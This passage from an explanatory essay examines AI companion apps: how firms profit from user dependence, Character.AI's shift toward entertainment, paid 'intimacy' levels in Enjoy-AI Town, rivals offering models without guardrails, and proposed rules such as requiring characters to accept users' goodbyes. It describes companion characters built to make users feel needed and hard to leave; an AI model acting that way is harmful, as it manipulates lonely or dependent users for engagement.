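Companies also influence what people choose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a relationship-seeking model for a month increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single session had no clear effect a month later. Subscribers may therefore want a devoted character partly because they have already had one. Many users are also badly informed. Campo told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he can read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site promises users that their conversations are encrypted.

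An optional setting could suit both groups of adults by letting them choose a bedtime or a weekly limit that the character would help them keep. The company would lose little income from contented users, who could ignore the setting. A dependent user may switch it off at one in the morning, so the company could delay any change until the next day. The people who most need a limit may never set one, which is a reason to train every character to accept a goodbye whatever the user's settings.

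### Turning companions into entertainment

Character.AI tried to change what it was selling. Under Karandeep Anand, it added video feeds and storytelling features, and its bankruptcy filing describes "a first in kind" entertainment platform, Bot Mutiny reports. Anand told CNBC he hoped ending open-ended chat for minors "raises the bar for everybody else".

The case for this change is that entertainment doesn't have to make users feel needed. A story can end, and its audience can leave without feeling that they are abandoning anyone. A company can also charge for new episodes, costumes or worlds instead of for affection. Disney evidently saw some value in the business, since it bid for a licence and, according to Rijo, had hired the company's chief executive before the bankruptcy.

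Calling an app entertainment does not stop people from using its characters for companionship. Nearly all the Character.AI users who shared their chats with Zhang and colleagues had used characters this way. To reduce dependence, a company would have to change what characters do when a user becomes attached, not just the app's stated purpose.

Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation game with AI characters, shows how much money this approach can make. Players take on roles such as a tramp who becomes a billionaire, and collect property and pets. The app earned about $91,000 in November 2025. In the 30 days to 28 November 2026 it earned $3.01 million, almost five times as much as in the previous 30 days, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). Downloads grew by 74% over the same period, so most of the revenue growth came from higher spending per download.

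However, the game also sells closeness. Players spend one currency on gifts that raise their "intimacy" with a character and another on story chapters and important interactions. A subscription makes relationships progress faster. Some players may treat these levels as points in a game, while others pay because they want the character to love them. The income figures do not separate these groups, and one exceptional month cannot show how long players stay.

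Entertainment is not necessarily cheaper to provide, either. Character.AI said in a filing that the field "has proven to be costly to develop and grow". Generating video usually takes far more computing than generating text, so a company that replaced chat with video could go bankrupt even if it reduced dependence.

### Rules for every competitor

A company that restrains its characters on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every company could reduce that loss enough for restraint to increase profit. Suppose a company halves the hours of the subscriber in the first example, some subscribers leave for a less restrained rival, and average retention falls from ten months to six. Its profit per subscriber falls from $52 to $45.60. If every rival had to follow the same rule, fewer people would leave. If average retention were then eight months, the company would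 make $60.80 per subscriber, more than it did before the safeguard.

After Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, rivals competed for its users. Dennis Colley, a Canadian developer, launched the platform HereHaven in January 2026 and said its core users were "16 to 25, give or take". "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," Colley told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Luong won OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. OpenCharacter let people connect models without safety guardrails, and Luong said most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play.

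Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Megan Garcia, calls this "a race to the bottom". Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, expects stronger age checks to drive users away, which gives a small company a reason not to introduce them first. Users who leave have many other apps to choose from. Gadget Review counted 128 companion apps launched in 2025, and Indicator puts the number in app stores at almost 500. One of them, Linky, took in $700,000 in a month.

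The smallest services have probably taken only a small part of Character.AI's audience of about 12 million monthly users. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue when Campo spoke to the Bureau. OpenCharacter had 100,000 users, who averaged about 30 minutes a day, while the heaviest 1% spent three to four hours. A small service can still be unsafe for its users, but these figures suggest that rules for the largest few companies would cover most use.

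Supporters of binding rules want them to apply to design as well as content. The Autonomy Institute wants regulators to ban features that make money from dependence, including paid "relationship upgrades". Baroness Kidron, a member of Britain's House of Lords, wants AI chatbots to meet safety rules before release, as toys and medicines must. Nolan reports that Jain has also called for more action from lawmakers and regulators.

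A ban on relationship upgrades would directly affect the income of Replika and Enjoy-AI Town, among others. It would be fairly easy to enforce, since inspectors could see what an app sells without reading anyone's chats. Companies could still offer a warm character for a flat monthly fee. A rule against training on engagement would address the problem closer to its source, but regulators would need access to private training records to check compliance.

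Rules also have limits. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, points out that banning services one at a time doesn't "eliminate demand". Some users already teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks, so a determined developer could quickly replace a banned site. But most people won't build their own companion, and a rule can substantially reduce dependence even if it doesn't reach everyone.

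Enforcement through Apple's and Google's app stores would miss services that people reach through a browser. An analysis of 110 companion sites estimated that they get 46 million to 91 million visits a month from Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated that the country's companion sector earned about £1.3 billion in 2024, whereas app-store data show $82 million worldwide for the first half of 2025. The two estimates must define the market very differently, but the gap suggests that much of the business may be outside the app stores.

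A rule for companion apps alone would also leave out the general assistants that many people use for company. A third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues recruited had turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only about 5% a dedicated companion. Under such a rule, a lonely user could switch to an assistant that had become just as hard to leave. A requirement to accept users' goodbyes could cover both kinds of service and still let them be friendly.
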